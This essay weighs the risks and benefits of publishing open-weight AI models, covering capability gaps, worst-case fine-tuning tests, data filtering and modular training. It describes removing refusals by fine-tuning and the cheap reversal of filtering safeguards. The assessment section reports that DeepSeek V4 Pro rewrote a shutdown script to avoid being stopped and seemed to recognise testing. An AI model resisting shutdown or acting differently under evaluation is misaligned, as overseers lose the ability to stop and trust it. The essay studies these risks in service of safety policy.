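Other groups have measured general ability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) combines tests of software, science, mathematics and hacking. It tested DeepSeek's model in April and reported the results on May 1 (CAISI, 2026), then published its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) in July. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they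 can complete. The most recent figures, from December 3, are in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). For each open model, Raschka looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score.

| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 |
| Barry | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
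| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| CAISI | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| Edwards and Emberson | General | Best open models since January 2026 | 4 on average |
| Mozilla | Length of task | Open models as a group | About 4.4 |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 at publication, 3 by December 3 |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo, the best US open model | About 6 |

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. Developers may train on public benchmarks, accidentally or deliberately, which inflates their models' scores. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own private test. I trust the private tests more, so I think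 the longer gaps are probably more accurate.

The gap also grows every day until the next open release, which is why Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, went from 64 days behind to 93 in a month. All these figures leave out the stronger models that companies keep for themselves. If a company published one of those, the public would get a model whose equivalent might otherwise take much longer to become available.

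A gap in general capability can mislead about a particular danger. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working attacks and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights. The best open model overall may not be the best open model for hacking, so an assessor should use the gap in the capability of concern.

It is harder to tell how far open models lag in biology. In April 2026 SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, tested an early version of GPT-5.5 with its biological content filter off. The model scored 52% on questions about practical virology, higher than every human expert who had taken the test. An open model that first matched that score this December would be eight months behind. On graduate-level science questions, the gap has almost disappeared. CAISI recorded 91.4% for GLM-5.2 and 92.9% for Mythos Preview, a difference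 within the margin of error. The same models scored 21.4% and 57.2% on building software attacks, so scientific knowledge may be reaching the public sooner than hacking skill. But a test can't separate strong models when they all score above 90%, and exam scores are a poor measure of how much a model would help in a laboratory.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that publishing a model raises expected harm by the same amount every month until somebody else publishes a comparable one. From then on, attackers would have had the capability anyway. So:

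added harm = T × rise in expected harm per month

Here T is the number of months until a comparable model would be public anyway. For example, using invented numbers, if publication adds 2 units of harm a month, it adds 12 units in total when T is 6 and 2 units when T is 1.

The measured gap between open and closed models is a rough estimate of T for an owner that publishes the weights on the day its model first becomes available. T is smaller if the owner waits. For example, if the gap is 6 months and the owner offers only hosted access for the first 4, T is 2 months and the added harm falls to 4 units. If the model is no better than what people can already download, T is zero.

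The same total can represent steady harm or a small chance of a disaster. A rise of 2 units a month could be a steady increase in fraud, or it could be a 1-in-500 chance each month of an attack that does 1,000 units of damage. A government might reasonably give up more to avoid the attack than to avoid the fraud.

The rise is also unlikely to stay constant, because attackers gain most before defenders adapt. Suppose it is 5 units in the first month, then 3, 2, 1, 1 and 0. Six months still add up to 12 units, but a one-month gap adds 5 instead of 2. The simple formula would then understate the effect of a short gap. The early months mattered with Mythos Preview. Anthropic first gave it only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software before a comparable open model arrived. If Anthropic had published the weights in April, attackers could have started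 looking for the same flaws immediately.

If no one else would ever publish a comparable model, T is infinite and the sum can't be calculated. At 2 units a month, the harm reaches 24 units after a year and 240 after ten, and keeps growing for as long as the model is useful to attackers. The assessor then has to replace T with the time defenders need to make the capability harmless. If that is 18 months, publication adds 36 units. If there is no good defense, as may be true of some biological attacks, the assessor has no finite number to use in place of T and can't discount the harm by arguing that someone else will publish a comparable model soon.

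T can also depend on the decision it is supposed to inform. If three owners have equally dangerous models and each expects the others to publish within a month, each might calculate an added harm of 2 units and publish. But if all three would otherwise have held back for a year, together they have added 24 units, even though each did the arithmetic correctly. The measured gaps come from a world in which several companies keep publishing, so they are a fair guide for one owner acting alone but a poor one for a government considering a rule that would bind everybody.

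### When each release raises the baseline

The main objection to the method is that every release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose a rule forbids any release that adds more than 5 points on another invented scale, which measures a model's danger from 0 upward. A single model that jumped from 0 to 20 would fail, but ten successive models that each added 2 points would all pass and leave the public with the same capability. An owner could even split one large release into several small ones to stay under the limit.

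I think the objection is correct but incomplete. Developers release open models every few weeks, so any one of them can look minor compared with the last.

The usual reply is to add a fixed danger threshold. If no published model may score above 12, the first six releases in the example pass, but the seventh, which would score 14, fails however little it adds to the sixth. In *Red Lines*, Remler (2026) makes a related argument that the US government should judge Chinese models by what they can do, not by how far they trail American ones. He argues that relative rankings lead to complacency when the American lead grows and defeatism when it shrinks. Remler is writing about national security, not release rules, but an owner who compares a model only with its latest competitor can make the same mistake.

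Uplift trials can set a fixed point of this kind through their choice of control group. In a March 2026 trial by Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, the control group had only ordinary internet search. Measured against that group, the effect of better models accumulates across generations. If the control group had used the best open model available, each new model would have looked like a small step. A careful assessor would make both comparisons, using the open-model baseline to measure what a release adds and the search baseline to measure the total uplift so far.

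A fixed threshold still needs revising. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* predicts that researchers will have to adjust its scoring and threshold values as ordinary models improve. Some adjustment is reasonable, for example when a test has become too easy to measure anything. But if assessors raise the limit simply because models have passed it, the drift comes back. A threshold tied to an outcome, such as whether a novice could complete a particular kind of attack, is harder to move unnoticed than one tied to a benchmark score.

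The threshold is also awkward once another company has published a model above it. It still forbids publishing another such model, even though the marginal calculation suggests that holding it back would prevent little harm. Most of the harm the threshold can prevent therefore comes from the first model to cross it.

A more optimistic reply is that small steps are safer than large ones because they give warning. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times as effective, and that governments will react strongly to the first deaths. The essay concedes that there may be no attack in between, because bioterrorism is rare and AI progress is fast. The warning would be more useful for hacking, where attacks happen every day and an increase would be noticed quickly. But it would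 come too late for models already released, because a ban could not recall them.

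## Testing a model as strangers could run and alter it

Marginal comparisons and fixed danger thresholds both require measuring what the model can do. Owners test their hosted products with filters in place, but people who download the weights can run the model without the filters, retrain it and connect it to other software. In worst-case testing, the owner or an outside tester does these things before publication and measures what the model can then do.

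### Why tests of a hosted product are not enough

Suppose a hosted model refuses 99 out of 100 dangerous requests. It may lack the knowledge to answer them, or it may have the knowledge and still refuse. Users get no answer either way. The difference matters once the weights are published, because fine-tuning can remove refusals with little effort, while adding missing knowledge takes more.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) add in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that an owner can't rely on filters published alongside the weights, because anyone running the model can switch them off. The owner also can't withdraw a bad release. OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a hosted model, after outside testers found that the update encouraged self-harm. OpenAI can't do the same with the larger gpt-oss model, which people were downloading from Hugging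 Face more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote the paper.

Even developers of open models have often tested only the version they released. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that Google and Meta had estimated the dangers of their open models from how often those models refused unsafe requests. Refusal rates are useful to a company checking how its chatbot behaves, but they show little about what a determined attacker could get from the model.

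A release test therefore has to start without the outside safeguards. It should also include fine-tuning by experts, since publication lets the most skilled attackers work on the model for as long as they like and share the result. Testers should give the model the tools that real users would, such as a web browser, a command line, or software that splits a long job among several copies of the model. DeepSeek has begun to require part of this. Under a policy published on December 3, the company must test its more capable models without guardrails before releasing their weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

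### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could before the company published it. They imagined an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and at least a million dollars for computing, but unable to train a comparable model from scratch. They played this attacker by training a near-final version of the larger gpt-oss model with OpenAI's most effective in-house methods.

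The researchers first produced a version of the model that almost never refused requests and kept its general abilities. Starting from that version, they worked on biology and cybersecurity. They left out self-improvement, the third danger that OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was far from a worrying level and that a little more training would not get it there.

OpenAI trained the model on specialist biology problems and on searching the web while it worked. The company then measured the model with four in-house tests, which covered planning a biological attack, the practical know-how that scientists seldom write down, and finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It compared the model with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with a version of its own closed model, o3, that did not refuse requests.

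Testing only the released model can badly understate what an altered version can do. On long written questions about the stages of a biological attack, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. The fine-tuned model still scored below the experts on debugging laboratory procedures, even though the team had built training data for that skill.

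The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on unwritten know-how and lower on the other three tests. SecureBio ran four more tests with OpenAI. On these, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a web browser. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the strongest open model in biology, but on most tests an open model that people could already download scored at or near the level of the ordinary gpt-oss.

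For cybersecurity, the team trained the model on 264 hacking puzzles and held back a set of professional-level puzzles for the final test. Fine-tuning raised the score by less than the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss did better than o3. The team also tested models on five simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a sequence of steps. No model, including o3, completed any of them without hints.

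The two subjects differed because most of the gain in biology came from ending refusals and adding the browser, whereas in cybersecurity the model had never refused and seldom used the browser, even after training. It failed in cybersecurity because it was bad at long tasks in general. It misjudged time limits, mishandled its tools and gave up on promising approaches, and more practice at hacking did little to fix these problems.

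OpenAI's decision to release the model depended on whether an attacker could raise it to what the company calls High capability, and on whether publication would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. A model is rated High in biology if it can give a novice meaningful help, beyond what they could get otherwise, in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either subject. Wallace and colleagues wrote that the release might add a little to the biological capabilities already available, and that their findings contributed to the decision to publish.

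The conclusion was reasonable on this evidence, but the margin in biology was not large. The fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3, which OpenAI had placed below High, while the company was already treating ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, as High. OpenAI also defined the threshold, ran most of the tests and judged the result. But the team did not fine-tune the rival open models, so it probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what attackers could already get.

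The cybersecurity result is now a poor guide to open models in general, since GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own by September 2026. Wallace and colleagues had predicted that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at the same pace.

### An outside assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro

OpenAI tested its own model, but DeepSeek paid Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, to test the August 2026 version of V4 Pro. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that the two agreed on the fee in advance and that DeepSeek had no part in designing the tests, running them or approving the findings.

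The assessment covers cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation and loss of control, meaning behavior that would make the model hard for people to supervise or stop. Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) counts 36 evaluations: 16 of what the model can do, 13 of how it tends to behave and 7 of how well it resists attack. Concordia AI tested the model with and without guardrails and compared it with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the April version of V4 Pro.

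The August model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best closed and best open models in all five areas. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. In biology, it beat human baselines on some tests and might help with tasks such as working out why a lab experiment failed, but these results do not show that it could help with every stage of making a weapon.

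The safeguards were much weaker than the ordinary scores suggested. When testers adapted their attacks to the model's defenses, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails raised its scores under attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. The August version was much safer than the April one, but Concordia AI warned that the risk remained, especially where people run the weights without outside guardrails. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that the American group FAR.AI had earlier found the model's built-in safeguards brittle.

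The assessment confirms two figures that news coverage highlighted. The model rewrote a shutdown script to avoid being shut down in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. A month earlier, a Chinese safety group had also found that DeepSeek's latest model could disable software meant to shut it down, as AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported.

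The 40% figure is the relevant one for a decision about publishing, but the evaluators advised caution in interpreting the results because they often saw signs in this kind of test that the model recognized it was being tested. A model that notices a test might behave better than usual, or it might treat the script as a puzzle to solve. The figure also concerns a different danger from the one OpenAI studied. It matters most to people who run the model as an agent and expect to be able to stop it, and it is little evidence of whether an attacker could use the model to make a weapon.

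The assessment goes further than a test of the hosted product, but it is not a worst-case test of the kind OpenAI ran. Concordia AI tested the model as a black box, sending it text through an interface, so its results don't show what the model could do after someone had retrained it for harm. DeepSeek launched the model on August 13, and the assessment came out in late November, too late for outsiders to use it to argue against the release. Tencent's timing was better. Stan notes that it had two safety firms test its Hy4 model before release.

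### Filtering the training data

If refusals are easy to remove, an owner might try to publish a model that has no dangerous knowledge to reveal. Developers first tried to do this by "unlearning", which means training a finished model to lose particular knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that current unlearning methods fail after a few steps of hostile fine-tuning, each a small adjustment of the weights. This seems to happen because the knowledge is still in the model.

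The alternative is to remove the dangerous material before training, so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters (weights), trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Software searched every document for terms from a list related to biological threats and kept those with fewer than two, which made up more than 90% of the collection. The stricter version of the filter discarded all the others. In a milder version, a small classifier checked some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

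The filtered models did no worse on unrelated subjects. On the harder of two biology tests, where a model could not compare the possible answers, they scored no better than chance. The team tried to teach them the missing material with up to 10,000 steps of training and about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much retraining as models protected by the best methods applied after training. Harmless fine-tuning, which often damages other safeguards by accident, did not restore the knowledge.

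A filtered model's known weakness is that it can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the model a relevant scientific abstract, it answered questions about it well. Circuit breaking, which scrambles how the model processes the subject, made it harder for the model to use supplied text. But no combination of defenses worked when an attacker both retrained the model and supplied the text.

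This weakness is less serious when the information is easy to find, because a person could look it up without the model. It is more serious when the information is hard to understand, because a capable model could explain a paper that a novice could not follow. The 6.9-billion-parameter models were not capable enough to show how much this matters. They were weaker than other open models of their size, and the team had not trained them to act as assistants.

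Filtering has also failed in practice at least once. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of the gpt-oss training data and roughly halved some other biology data. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in the same way, and found no clear difference in biology scores. Casper and colleagues think the outcome may depend on how a developer filters the data, but developers rarely publish enough detail for anyone to check.

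Filtering also seems to work only for knowledge. Toxic language and willingness to obey harmful requests do not depend on a few specialized documents, and filtering for them has sometimes made models easier to attack. Whether filtering can work for hacking is unsettled, since offensive and defensive skills overlap so much. The gpt-oss experiment gives a reason for pessimism about hacking. If a model fails at hacking because it manages long tasks badly, it will get better at hacking as developers make it better at long tasks, and filtering out hacking manuals would not prevent that.

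### How much retraining it takes to undo a filter

Later studies suggest that filtering has more room for improvement but is also easier to undo than it first appeared. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on protein sequences. Researchers usually publish the weights of such models, and some could help to design dangerous pathogens. The team trained models with up to 3 billion parameters on data that excluded viral proteins. These models were worse than unfiltered ones at predicting viral proteins and about as good on others, and for most tasks the gap grew with model size. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for at most about $80 of computing time, even for the largest model.

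Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that someone with suitable data ready could reverse the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100. This estimate is compatible with the figures of 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens because computing power is cheap at this scale. O'Brien and colleagues themselves wrote that 10,000 steps was not very much, and that an attacker able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run more.

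They thought the main obstacle would be getting good data. The relatively harmless collection they used had cost more than $200,000 to make, including its tests, and dangerous data should be harder to assemble. How much protection filtering gives therefore depends on what data the attacker can collect. Filtering may help considerably where the relevant knowledge is scattered or secret, but it helps little with viral proteins, whose sequences are in standard research databases.

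Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to strengthen filtering by also training the model against the filtered subject, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous one. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text, then interrupted ordinary training every 50 steps to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. Afterward, they measured how much medical text each model had to be trained on before it could predict unseen medical papers as well as a model trained without a filter.

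| Model size | Tokens needed after filtering alone | Tokens needed after filtering and suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.39 million | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 |

The ratio grows quickly with model size, which is encouraging because frontier models are far larger than any of these. But 2.09 million tokens is about one ten-thousandth of what the largest model was trained on, so even a 20-fold improvement leaves only a small obstacle. When the attack lasted longer, the suppressed models also lost their advantage on medical exam questions over models whose developers had filtered individual words instead of whole documents. Suppression also made the largest model somewhat worse at biology, the nearest subject the researchers wanted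 to keep.

### Training a model with removable parts

Anthropic calls filtering a blunt instrument because it produces one model with one fixed set of capabilities. A developer that wanted to give advanced virology to approved laboratories and withhold it from everyone else would have to train two models, which is too expensive at the frontier. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, July 2026), by researchers at AE Studio and Anthropic, describes a way to get both from one training run.

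In ordinary training, any text can change any of the weights. The new method adds a small group of extra weights, called a module, to each layer for each dangerous subject. When the model trains on virology text, the software updates the virology module more often than the general weights, and sometimes freezes the general weights. Most of what the model learns about virology therefore ends up in the module, and deleting the module removes it.

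The researchers first tried this on children's stories, where they could delete topics such as aliens. They then trained a model with 800 million parameters on general text and four sensitive subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialized code. Deleting a subject's module worked nearly as well as never training on the subject. The resulting model also resisted malicious fine-tuning about as well as one trained on filtered data, while a model treated with an unlearning method recovered almost all of the removed knowledge.

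As model size increased from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the stripped models fell further behind complete models on virology, and fine-tuning restored less. But the larger stripped models were still better at virology than the smaller ones. A danger threshold depends on absolute ability, so a large enough model might cross it even with the module removed.

Modular training has one clear advantage over filtering when the data isn't fully labeled by subject, as is usual with text from the internet. When only half of the text was labeled, modular training isolated the dangerous subjects better than filtering did.

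This approach could let an owner publish the weights without the dangerous modules and offer the complete model through hosted access. The owner would have to delete the modules from the published copy, because anyone who downloaded a model with them switched off could switch them on again. Publication would then release less than a thief could get by breaking into the owner's servers, where the complete model would be stored. In its July statement on open weights, Anthropic called this line of research promising and said that testing should determine whether it reduces the risk enough.

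The method is so far only a laboratory result, and Anthropic has not used it in its production models. Roland and colleagues list as an open problem how to turn such a model into an assistant that follows instructions. A stripped model closely resembles a filtered one, so it probably has the same weaknesses. Someone with the right data could retrain it, and it could presumably still read a dangerous document that a user supplied.

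### How release tests mislead

A model's score depends partly on how hard the tester works at elicitation, which means getting the model to show its full ability. Wallace and colleagues list several ways their elicitation may have fallen short. Their hacking data included plenty of code-breaking but no previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model only a basic browser and command line. They also did not try putting back the biological documents that OpenAI had filtered out, as a determined attacker might. A low score may therefore show only that these testers could not make the model do something, whereas a high score proves that it can. O'Brien and colleagues likewise say that their own attacks can show only the least that an attacker could achieve.

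An assessor can reduce this problem by asking how much the testers spent, what data and tools they had, and whether a second team got further. Improvement that levels off after several approaches is better evidence than one failed attempt. OpenAI's cybersecurity tests did fairly well by this standard because the team also tried other training methods and repeated sampling, none of which raised the score by more than four percentage points.

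A good test can also go out of date, because other people keep improving the software used with published weights. Wallace and colleagues cite earlier research in which software that tracked a model's progress and divided its work made it better at hacking. They estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts would expose an attacker on a live network, but not one searching open-source code in private, and each attempt gets cheaper as computing does. The owner of a hosted model can repeat the test when better tools appear and tighten access in response. Once the weights are published, the owner can no longer restrict access, so it needs to leave some margin for tools that don't exist yet.

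Test scores are also only indirect evidence of actual harm. Most of OpenAI's biology tests used harmless tasks that resemble steps in making a weapon. A model could score 46% on the multiple-choice test that O'Brien and colleagues started from by always picking the longest of the four answers. They removed questions that models could answer without reading them, but even the improved version measured only knowledge of facts. Glarou and Jaggi measured only how well models predicted medical text and answered medical questions, neither of which is dangerous.

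These errors can make a model look more dangerous than it is as well as less. Fine-tuned gpt-oss scored higher than experts at writing about biological attacks but lower at correcting laboratory procedures, so an assessor who saw only one of those results would overestimate or underestimate the danger. Wallace and colleagues also compared the risk of models by test scores alone, though they acknowledged that other properties might matter, such as how easy a model is to fine-tune or how often it makes things up. A slightly weaker model that runs on an ordinary computer could help more attackers than a stronger one that needs a data center.

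## Weighing the benefits of publication

A worst-case test can show that a model is dangerous, but that isn't enough to decide whether to publish the weights, because withholding them also has drawbacks. Withholding them can limit independent research, private use and competition. It also leaves users dependent on suppliers and governments that can cut off their access, and concentrates power in the few companies able to train frontier models.

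The marginal method applies to these benefits as it does to harm. People who can't download a frontier model can usually still use it through hosted access, or download an older model, so an assessor should credit a release only with what its weights add to those alternatives, not with everything people have done with open weights. If another company would publish a comparable model six months later, publishing now gives both honest users and attackers a six-month head start.

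### Research and private use

A researcher who has the weights can retrain the model, examine its internal workings and repeat an experiment years later on the same version. Under hosted access, the owner decides how much researchers may see, and can change or retire the model halfway through a study. Ben Brooks argues in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that auditors and regulators can also check an open model for hidden faults, such as a tendency to put back doors in code, before anyone relies on it. Özcan and colleagues, who favor limits, agree that open-weight models make breakthrough research possible.

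Brooks also gives a rough measure of use. By August 2025, developers had shared more than 38,000 models derived from Mistral's, 140,000 from Meta's Llama and 160,000 from Alibaba's Qwen. These counts are evidence of a great deal of experimentation, but they don't measure how much of it was useful. They are also weak evidence about frontier models, since people made most of these variants from models that were already behind the frontier. Weights alone don't meet every scientific need, because they usually come without the training data. *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, calls for fully open-source models for science and society.

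Private use matters to anyone who can't safely send text to someone else's server. Users of a hosted model must trust its owner to keep their text confidential, while a person who runs the weights on their own machine doesn't have to send the text to anyone. Alex Gladstein, who trains activists with the Human Rights Foundation, argues in the Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* that a dissident who plans a protest with ChatGPT or Claude leaves a record that a government could request from the company or a spy could steal. Hosted models also generally require a credit card from a bank the company trusts, which excludes billions of people. Gladstein has seen activists use AI assistants to build online museums for political prisoners and ways to communicate when the internet is down.

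His evidence comes from his own work, and he admits that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the assistants that activists need. The strongest open models are far too big for a laptop. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), and even at half a byte per weight it would need 1.4 terabytes of memory. A dissident would have to rent a server to run it, which would bring back part of the privacy problem. A newspaper or hospital with its own machines could benefit more. For individuals, the private-use argument mostly supports publishing small models, and a limit on dangerous frontier models would not affect most of those until small models become dangerous too.

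### Competition and price

Publication tends to lower prices, because any company with enough chips can sell access to the same model. Forkast's *25 tech giants defend open weight AI* lists DeepSeek V4 Flash at $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens, against $10 and $50 for Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 costs about 70 times as much for input and 180 times as much for output, but it is also more capable, so the comparison exaggerates the savings from openness. The UK institute's comparison of V4-Pro with Opus 4.5 is fairer, because it covered only tasks that both models always solved. V4-Pro was still about 45 times cheaper.

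Customers have responded to the prices. Forkast reports that Chinese models, most of the leading ones open-weight, rose from under 2% of the tokens passing through OpenRouter in late 2024 to more than 50% by June 2026. Because OpenRouter gives developers access to many companies' models, its users are unusually willing to switch. Large companies are less willing. Hrant Kostanyan writes in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) that three providers account for about 88% of American businesses' use of AI through programming interfaces. Kostanyan works for Reflection, which develops open-weight models, so he has a reason to stress the concentration.

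### Protection from a shutoff

Users can lose access to a hosted model overnight for reasons that have nothing to do with them. *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (RANE, 2026) reports that on June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) says the Trump administration effectively forced both models off the market. A foreign laboratory that depended on Fable 5 had to find another model, whereas no government could have switched off a model the laboratory had already downloaded.

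Many governments now want AI that no foreigner can withdraw. *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (Center for a New American Security, 2026) counts 184 government-backed projects in 67 countries, up from one in January 2023. Most national models whose developers disclose a starting point are fine-tuned versions of foreign open-weight models. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) found that Llama accounted for 14 of the 36 recorded starting points at the end of 2025, including those of national models in Saudi Arabia, Indonesia and Greece. The benefit spreads further, because 43 of the 50 national model projects had released their own weights or announced that they would.

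A country with its own copy of a model's weights can keep using that model, but it may not get access to the next one. Chavez notes that Meta declined to publish its Muse Spark model after safety reviews, and that Alibaba has signaled a more closed approach to Qwen. On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology but exempts hosted access through programming interfaces. Foreigners could therefore keep using hosted access, which is the form a supplier can most easily cut off.

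In CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, Vivek Chilukuri wrote that the draft could mark a shift in Beijing's long support for open weights and affect every country trying to become self-reliant. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke argued that Beijing was showing it could stop the flow of open models without yet doing so, and that foreign start-ups and research institutions would suffer even more than China's own industry. Fear of being cut off has led more governments to train models from scratch. Such models now make up about 40% of national model projects, and CNAS finds that all of them lag far behind the frontier. They can still be useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted one to translate confidential documents, and it outperformed one of Meta's Llama models at the task.

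Some critics doubt that free weights bring much independence. A September 2026 article in Lawfare compares China's open models to the subsidized equipment that Chinese companies used to enter poorer countries' telephone networks, and argues that the weights are useless without the hardware and software around them. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that Europe would merely exchange one dependency for another by adopting Chinese models uncritically. Both objections are fair, but a country that holds the weights has time to replace the surrounding hardware and software, time it doesn't have when a hosted service stops.

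### Power over the most capable models

Brooks worries more broadly about what he calls digital feudalism. If frontier models become necessary for ordinary work, small businesses and public agencies will have to rent them from a few companies on whatever terms those companies set. He wants governments to permit publication by default, even at the frontier, and to restrict it only when a model poses an unacceptable risk that they can't reduce with less burdensome measures. Like Kapoor and Narayanan, he argues that defenses outside the model can also stop an attack.

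The strongest argument for publishing frontier models in particular is that it limits the power a company gets from having the best model. Older open models are good enough for many private and commercial uses, but they do little to limit that power. Publication is only a partial check, because it lets others run the published model but doesn't enable them to train future ones, and the owner can keep its next model secret. Brooks concedes that if progress depends mainly on spending, only a few rich companies will be able to train frontier models, and they may share them only for a time or under restrictive licenses.

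### The open letter of July 2026

While US officials considered barring American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, 25 companies and other organizations responded on July 24, 2026 with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The first signers included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mistral, Mozilla and Hugging Face. OpenAI and Google, which sell mostly closed models, signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). A later copy, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists 273 signers, including Amazon, SpaceX, Intel and AMD but not Anthropic.

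The signers make the economic case for access, competition and customers' control over their own data. They also argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't see, and that dependence on a few of them creates single points of failure. They add that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability, and that a large community of researchers can find an open model's weaknesses and build safeguards for it. They compare this with open-source software, where public scrutiny has often improved security. They want the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, pay for shared data and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions".

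The letter acknowledges that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since the developer loses control of them and altered versions are hard to trace, but it argues that protections should respond to real and demonstrated harms. That standard suits fraud, which is common enough to measure and rarely catastrophic. It would be a poor standard for a model that could help start a pandemic, because the harm would not be demonstrated until a pandemic had begun. The letter gives no rule for a model that has failed a danger test but has not yet hurt anyone.

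Its economic argument also depends less on frontier models than its title suggests. The signers recommend small, specialized models for most work and would reserve frontier-scale capability for problems that need it. A limit that covered only the few most dangerous models would preserve most of the savings.

### Whether access favors defenders

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied on July 27. He opposes a ban on American use of Chinese models and agrees with much of the letter, including that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". But he disputes the signers' assumptions that openness helps with safeguards and favors defenders.

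Flaws in a published model's safeguards are harder to fix than flaws in open-source software. When someone finds a flaw in a web server, its users install the repair and attackers can no longer exploit the flaw on those machines. If a published model turns out to help people make a weapon, honest users can install a safer version, but attackers will keep the old one. Publication still has a benefit, because outside research on published models can improve the next model.

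Amodei's main example on defense is biology, where he worries that an attack could be much faster than the response. Defenders would have to detect the disease, then develop, test and manufacture a vaccine and get it to hundreds of millions of people. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American COVID-19 vaccine program, as evidence that this takes years even when it goes well. AI might shorten the design work, but much of the delay comes from trials, manufacturing and distribution. Vaccine researchers could also use the model through hosted access, so publishing the weights would add relatively little to the defense.

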